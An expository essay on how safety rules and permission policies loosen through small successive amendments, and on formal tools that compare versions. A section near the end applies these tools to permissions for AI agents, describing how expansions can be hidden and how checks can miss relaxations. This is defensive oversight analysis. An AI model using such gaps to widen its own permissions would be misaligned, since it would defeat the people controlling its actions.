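A cap limits the total only if the count is not reset. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues examined how Apple used differential privacy to collect data from Mac computers. Each item of data had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, but the software renewed its privacy budget daily, allowing a total loss of up to 16 a day. Apple disputed adding the losses this way. Each FDA clearance of a device similarly resets the count of changes.

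Some resets are justified. If the invoice company's board has examined the full $21,000 and decided the business is better off, the next $20,000 can reasonably start from there. The ledger should still show the original baseline, so the board can see at the third reset that it is about to approve a total of more than $60,000.

A new method of measurement can also act as a reset. Suppose a nuclear plant adopts a better risk model, and its calculated core damage frequency falls from 50 to 30 in a million. The plant now seems to have room for 22 more changes that each add 9 in 10 million. The old model may have been too pessimistic, but the plant is no safer than it was before the switch.

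NRC staff concluded in the 1990s that comparing results from two different methods could not show whether a change was acceptable. Plants must use the same method for the calculations before and after a change. The NRC now proposes to let plants adopt new methods for their safety analyses without separate approval if they follow a testing programme it has approved. This would encourage better analysis, but anyone keeping a running total would have to recalculate the earlier entries each time a plant adopted a new method.

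Proposers can also keep amendments out of the ledger by making them small. If the invoice company records only losses of $500 or more, 40 amendments of $499 use up almost the whole $20,000 without being recorded. Air regulators face a similar problem when existing factories expand. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a project is a major modification only if it significantly increases emissions, both by itself and after the factory counts its other recent increases and reductions. A company therefore has reason to divide a large project into several small ones. The EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2024) proposed a revised definition of "project" and more record-keeping for minor modifications.

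A cap may also encourage people to use all of it. A manager with $3,000 left in the ledger may propose a relaxation nobody needs, because otherwise another department will use the remainder. Without a cap, the manager would have to argue that the relaxation was worthwhile, but with one, it may seem enough to point out that the total is still below $20,000.

Radiation protection has long had a second rule to prevent this. American nuclear workers may receive up to 50 millisieverts a year, but their employers must also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below that limit. Most workers receive only a small fraction of the limit. The second rule is especially important because the limit resets every year, while scientists generally assume that cancer risk depends on a person's total dose.

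In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove the second rule. The dose limits themselves would stay the same (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). The NRC wants to reduce "subjectivity and unnecessary burden" (Washington Examiner, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably achievable’*). "Reasonably achievable" has no clear end point, so employers may spend a lot to avoid tiny doses, and an inspector can always ask for more.

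According to ANS's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, the NRC would replace the ALARA requirement with a graded approach to doses below the limits, and researchers have not established any dose below which the risk is zero. Whether this revision is sensible depends on how far doses rise once employers no longer have to minimise them. Comparing the old and new dose limits would show no relaxation.

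## Checking an amended specification against the original by machine

A ledger's accuracy depends on the estimates people enter in it. If a rule is precise enough to be a specification, a program can work out from the text which actions an amendment newly permits. It can compare the amended rule with the baseline as easily as with the previous version. Cloud computing companies already run such comparisons on the policies that control access to stored data, and since 2025 researchers have built similar tools for the permissions of AI agents.

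### Strict and approximate refinement

Write *A*(*S*) for the set of actions that a specification *S* permits. A new specification *S*₁ *refines* the baseline *S*₀ if it permits nothing that the baseline forbade:

*A*(*S*₁) ⊆ *A*(*S*₀).

The definition also covers requirements. A rule that the agent must log every transfer forbids unlogged transfers, so dropping the rule adds unlogged transfers to the permitted set.

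Strict refinement is transitive. If *S*₁ permits only what *S*₀ did, and *S*₂ permits only what *S*₁ did, then *S*₂ permits only what *S*₀ did. A test that compares each version with the previous one and accepts only refinements therefore can't let the rule become looser, however many amendments pass.

A useless rule can pass this test too, since a ban on all transfers refines every other transfer rule. *Interface Simulation Distances* (Černý, Chmelík and colleagues, 2012) uses a two-sided definition for software components. The new component must accept every input that the old one accepted, and it may produce only outputs that the old one could produce. An agent would fail this two-sided test if it stopped accepting invoices or started paying unlisted recipients.

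Many worthwhile amendments do permit something new, so a company may prefer to ask whether the new rule is nearly as strict. Let *d*(*S*₀, *S*₁) be the number of actions that *S*₁ permits and *S*₀ forbids, and suppose an amendment passes if this number is at most ε. Being nearly as strict does not carry over, because two steps of ε can add up to 2ε. But the total can't exceed the sum of the steps:

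*d*(*S*₀, *S*₂) ≤ *d*(*S*₀, *S*₁) + *d*(*S*₁, *S*₂).

This triangle inequality holds because any action that *S*₂ permits and *S*₀ forbids must have become permitted at one of the two steps, so the right-hand side includes it at least once. After *n* amendments the total is at most *n*ε, but the sum of the steps may overstate it. If one amendment adds ten recipients, a second removes them and a third restores them, adding up the steps counts those recipients twice, while comparing the result with the baseline counts them once.

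Suppose the invoice company's rule permits whole-dollar transfers of $1 to $1,000 to any of 20 listed recipients. If each pair of amount and recipient counts as one action, the rule permits 20,000 actions. Five amendments then each raise the cap by $100 and add two recipients.

| Amendments so far | Cap | Recipients | Permitted pairs | Added by the latest amendment | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the baseline |
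|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | – | – | – |
| 1 | $1,100 | 22 | 24,200 | 4,200 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | $1,200 | 24 | 28,800 | 4,600 | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | $1,300 | 26 | 33,800 | 5,000 | 17% | 69% |
| 4 | $1,400 | 28 | 39,200 | 5,400 | 16% | 96% |
| 5 | $1,500 | 30 | 45,000 | 5,800 | 15% | 125% |

A step test with a 25% limit passes all five amendments, while a baseline test with the same limit stops the second.

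A reviewer could also underestimate the total by looking at the settings separately. The cap and the list have each grown by only 50%, but the number of pairs is their product, so it has grown by 125% (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). Adding the percentage increases from each step also gives too low a total, 88%, because each percentage is measured from a larger base than the one before. The triangle inequality applies to the numbers of added pairs, which here sum to exactly 25,000.

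### Listing what changed between two policies

An access policy is a list of rules about who may do what to which data. The rules interact, so even a short edit can have effects its author did not foresee. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a program that compares two versions of a policy and lists every kind of request on which their decisions differ.

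Their main example is a university's policy on grades. Faculty can assign both internal and external grades, and students can receive external ones. An administrator then adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades, but carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight newly permitted combinations, four of which involve external grades. An alert reader would see the mistake even if nobody had written down that teaching assistants must not assign external grades. Fisler and colleagues point out that this is useful because organisations rarely have a complete list of the properties their policies should have.

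They also applied Margrave to the policy of a working program for managing academic conferences, which had 50 possible attributes of users, actions and data. Translating the policy took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds. But Margrave could handle only part of the language used to write such policies, and some of the errors it reported came from the translation.

Fisler and colleagues saw limited value in a yes-or-no test of refinement, because "administrators purposely break refinement" when they want to permit something new. A list of newly permitted requests is more useful because it shows a reviewer exactly what the reasons for the amendment have to justify.

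Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs comparisons on a much larger scale. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's tool Zelkova, which turns each policy into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request that one policy grants and the other refuses. If the solver proves that the new policy grants no request that the old one refuses, the new policy is a refinement. The proof covers every possible request, not just the sample that testing would cover.

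In one of their examples, the first policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets anybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The second policy grants everything the first does and much more, although its explicit ban makes it look protective. Under it, a stranger could read the answers and a student could read the class list.

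For any two policies, Zelkova reports whether the first is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent, or incomparable (each permits something the other forbids). In a sample of one million questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. The problem is extremely hard in the worst case, so the tool sometimes runs out of time and returns "unknown". A safety procedure should treat that answer as a failure, or a proposer could get a relaxation through by wording it in a complicated way. If two clauses forbid the same transfer and an amendment deletes one, the result would still be "equivalent", even though only one clause now forbids the transfer.

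### The same program as a step test or a baseline test

AWS made this kind of comparison available to its customers in 2023. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggested that security teams automatically approve policies that meet their standards and inspect the rest more closely.

AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a step test. Customers who edit a policy on the AWS website can check whether the new version grants access that the existing one does not. Programmers can run the same check on any two policies, and AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* directs them to sample reference policies that they can use in place of the existing version. The check becomes a baseline test if the reference policy stays fixed. An AWS tutorial shows how to set it up to run whenever a programmer proposes a change.

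AWS explains alongside the sample policies that the check returns PASS if it finds no new access and FAIL if it finds any. On the AWS website, the check also highlights the statement that grants the new access. But a fixed baseline can be awkward. Suppose the board approves the second amendment to the transfer rule for good reasons. Every later version that keeps the higher cap will fail against the original, even if its only other change is to remove a recipient, and staff may learn to ignore the failures. If they replace the reference with the amended rule to stop the failures, they are back to a step test.

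One solution is to use a reference looser than the current rule. Backes and colleagues describe such "boundary policies", including one that lets people download files only from the university's own network and leaves all other actions unrestricted. The company's board could write a boundary that permits transfers of up to $1,200 to a list of 24 recipients. The first two amendments would pass without a vote, and the third would go to the board. This works like a cumulative cap but needs no estimates, because the board has already examined the loosest rule that managers can adopt without a vote.

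### Counting permitted requests

A FAIL doesn't show whether an amendment permits one new request or a billion. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) presents Quacky, a tool that counts the requests that one policy permits and the other forbids, which is the distance *d* defined above. In one test, an ordinary solver listing such requests one at a time had found 3,125 after 20 minutes, while Quacky counted all 2.2 trillion within a second.

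To test Quacky, the researchers generated 546 variants of 29 policies that users had posted on AWS forums, mostly with edits meant to loosen them, such as dropping a condition. Quacky found that 308 variants were more permissive than the original, 156 were equivalent, 50 were stricter, and 32 permitted some new requests while forbidding some that had been allowed. A reviewer who assumed that every such edit loosened its policy would often have been wrong. The policies covered only three AWS services, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

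An amendment AWS made in December 2021 shows both the value of counting and its main weakness. AWS widened the policy that governs its automated support systems and mistakenly included GetObject, the action that reads the contents of stored files. A bot published the change, several users objected, and AWS removed the action.

| Version of the support policy | Permitted actions | Permitted requests |
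|---|---|---|
| Before the amendment | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With GetObject | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Removing GetObject lowers the count by a fifth, whereas removing a minor action, DescribeJob, makes no visible difference. Eiers and colleagues take this as evidence that reviewers learn more from a count than from a yes-or-no answer. But the corrected version still permits more than 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original. A reviewer who saw only these totals would have seen an enormous relaxation in both versions and could not have told that a single action was the problem.

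The counts are this large because they include every possible file name up to 100 characters long, and they depend heavily on that limit. In one of the researchers' tests, raising the limit from 18 characters to 19 increased the count for the same policy from 130,000 to 34 million. An organisation can avoid this by supplying a list of the files it actually has.

The checking program also needs a definition of what counts as one item. AWS treats a policy as public if it grants access beyond a small set of trusted parties. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) points out that a policy may look public merely because the program treats each internet address as a separate party.

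### Weights and who chooses them

A plain count treats a $1 transfer and a $1,500 transfer as equal. Weighting each permitted pair by its dollar amount, or looking only at the largest transfer the rule permits, gives a different result for the company's five amendments.

| Measure | Rise after one amendment | Rise after five | First amendment that a 25% baseline test stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted transfer | 10% | 50% | The third |
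| Number of permitted pairs | 21% | 125% | The second |
| Pairs weighted by dollar amount | 33% | 237% | The first |

The largest transfer is a sensible measure if the company mainly fears one big theft. Dollar weights make more sense if the agent is equally likely to make any of the permitted transfers by mistake. None of the three measures depends on who the recipients are. If a manager replaces one long-standing supplier with an unverified bank account, the new rule permits 1,000 pairs that the old one forbade. That is 5% of the baseline, so the amendment passes, but it may be more dangerous than all five of the others.

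The company could give unverified accounts a higher weight, but somebody has to choose how much higher, and a program can't check that choice. A manager who wants the cap raised will prefer the measure in the first row. The board should therefore choose the weights in advance, as with the yes-or-no questions about the cap. It should also see a list of the kinds of action that each amendment newly permits, because a total can hide an important one, as it nearly did with GetObject.

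### Distances for rules about sequences

Counting single requests does not suit rules about the timing or order of actions. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) uses the example of a railway crossing whose gates should close 60 seconds before a train arrives. A yes-or-no check rejects both a design that closes them 58 seconds before and one that closes them one second before. Measuring how many seconds late the gates close gives 2 for the first design and 59 for the second, which distinguishes a small fault from a deadly one.

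For systems that act repeatedly, *Simulation distances* (Cerny, Henzinger and Radhakrishna, 2012) defines distance with a game. The first player makes moves the system could make, and the second must match each one with a move the specification allows. When no such move exists, the second player may cheat but incurs a penalty. The distance is the average penalty per move over an endless game in which both play as well as they can.

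In their example, the specification allows at most two *b*'s in a row. Suppose each *b* is an unchecked payment by the company's agent. A system that repeats three unchecked payments and then a checked one forces the second player to cheat on one move in four, so its distance from the specification is 1/4. A system that never checks payments forces a cheat on one move in three, so its distance is 1/3. By this measure, abolishing checks is only slightly worse than allowing a third unchecked payment in a row, because the distance depends on how often a system breaks the rule, not on how much harm follows.

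Černý and colleagues define two more distances. One measures how much of the behavior permitted by the specification a system leaves unused. The other measures how many unexpected errors a system can make without violating the specification, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. All three distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between the first and last versions can't exceed the sum of the distances between successive versions.

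The 2012 paper with Chmelík lets the user set a separate weight for each kind of substitution in interfaces between components. The user must make sure that the weights of any two successive substitutions add up to at least the weight of the direct one. Suppose the company gives a weight of 1 to the change from a full check to a spot check, 1 to the change from a spot check to no check, and 5 to the change from a full check straight to no check. A proposer could then abolish the check in two steps with a total weight of 2. To prevent this, the company has to raise the weights of the small steps or lower the weight of the large one. The same condition applies to any set of weights that people assign to amendments by hand.

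Sometimes a single number isn't an appropriate measure of how much a specification has changed. *Defining and applying measures of distance between specifications*, by Jilani, Desharnais and Mili, uses distances that are only partly ordered, so some pairs of distances can't be ranked. If one amendment raises the cap and another drops the log, a partial order avoids falsely ranking one change as larger. But the company then can't apply one numerical limit to both.

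### Permissions for AI agents

*Progent* (2025) is a system that restricts which tools an AI agent may call, and its policy can change while the agent works. Progent uses a solver to classify each change as a "narrowing" if the new policy permits only calls that the old one permitted, and as an "expansion" otherwise. Restricting Slack messages to one recipient is a narrowing, while adding a tool is an expansion. An update that forbids a thousand calls but permits one new call is still an expansion, so nobody can hide a relaxation by bundling it with restrictions.

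A series of amendments that only narrow a policy can't permit anything the original didn't, but a series of expansions can, so somebody has to keep the original policy as a baseline for testing the amended one.

Comparing single calls is not enough when calls use up a permission. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to delete files A and B once each. In its ordered list of permissions, the first allows one deletion of B and the second allows one deletion of A. An amendment widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B to finish its task, but it can delete A again. Comparing single calls would miss this, because the agent could start by deleting either file both before and after the amendment.

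Agenra therefore compares whole sequences of calls. In a test on 51 revisions written by the researchers, it certified all 21 that preserved the agent's legitimate work and none of the 30 that did not. This certificate is refinement in reverse, since it guarantees that the new permissions still allow everything the old ones did. It does not show that the revision is safe. In one application, an agent was allowed to send a report at most once. Raising the limit to two preserved all its legitimate work but also let it send the report twice. Agenra searches for forbidden sequences separately, within a limited model of what the tools and human reviewers might do.

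### Keeping the definitions fixed

Before a program can compare two rules, somebody has to translate them into a formal language, and the comparison covers only what the translation captures. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a mail-handling agent whose policy is correct but whose translated policy omits the limits on recipients and content. The agent may then send something the user forbade even though each component enforces its own rules perfectly. The survey recommends showing users these limits when they approve a policy and recording the approved version, so that later checks enforce that version.

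According to *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026), a ban derived from ordinary prose may cover requests that the real policy grants, or it may be vacuous, meaning it never blocks anything. A program could correctly report that two vacuous bans are equivalent, but the company would learn nothing from this about the rule its staff thought they had.

Many safety rules depend on words that have no agreed formal translation. A solver can compare a 10% limit with a 25% limit. It cannot compare two wordings that Anthropic has used for its research threshold, AI that can "significantly advance" research and AI that "dramatically accelerates" it. Replacing such a word with a number makes later comparisons possible, but the replacement is itself an amendment. No program can determine whether that amendment relaxes the rule, because the original wording never defined exactly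 what was permitted. For those parts of a rule, people can judge a fixed set of cases under both wordings and look for answers that change.

A precise rule can also refer to something outside its text. Suppose the company's rule permits transfers of up to $1,000 to "approved suppliers", and the procurement department keeps the list. If the department adds ten names to the original 20, the number of permitted pairs of supplier and whole-dollar amount rises from 20,000 to 30,000. A program that compares only the two texts will report no difference. To detect the change, it has to insert the old list into the old rule and the new list into the new rule before comparing them.

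Assumptions can go out of date in the same way. In the grades example, Fisler and colleagues told Margrave to assume that nobody is both a student and a faculty member, and the program then left those cases out of its comparisons. If the university later hires a student to teach, the comparisons no longer cover everyone. Fisler and colleagues note that managers, not programmers, ultimately decide whether such roles may overlap.

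Tools change as well, but Agenra's guarantees assume that outside services return the same results under both policies. If a payment tool goes from accepting one recipient per call to accepting 50, a limit of one call a day allows payments to 50 recipients a day instead of one. *FAVA* (2026), another system that uses a solver to authorise agents' actions, likewise guarantees its results only for a fixed translation of the policy.

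A change to the world model, which predicts what an action will do, can also change what a rule permits. Suppose the rule permits any payment with an estimated fraud risk below 1%, and the company adopts a new fraud model whose estimates are half as high. The rule now permits payments that the old model put at between 1% and 2%, although its wording hasn't changed. To find out how much of a change comes from the rule and how much from the model, the company can run both versions of the rule with each model. It can do this years later only if it has kept the old model, the supplier list and the tool descriptions along with the original text.
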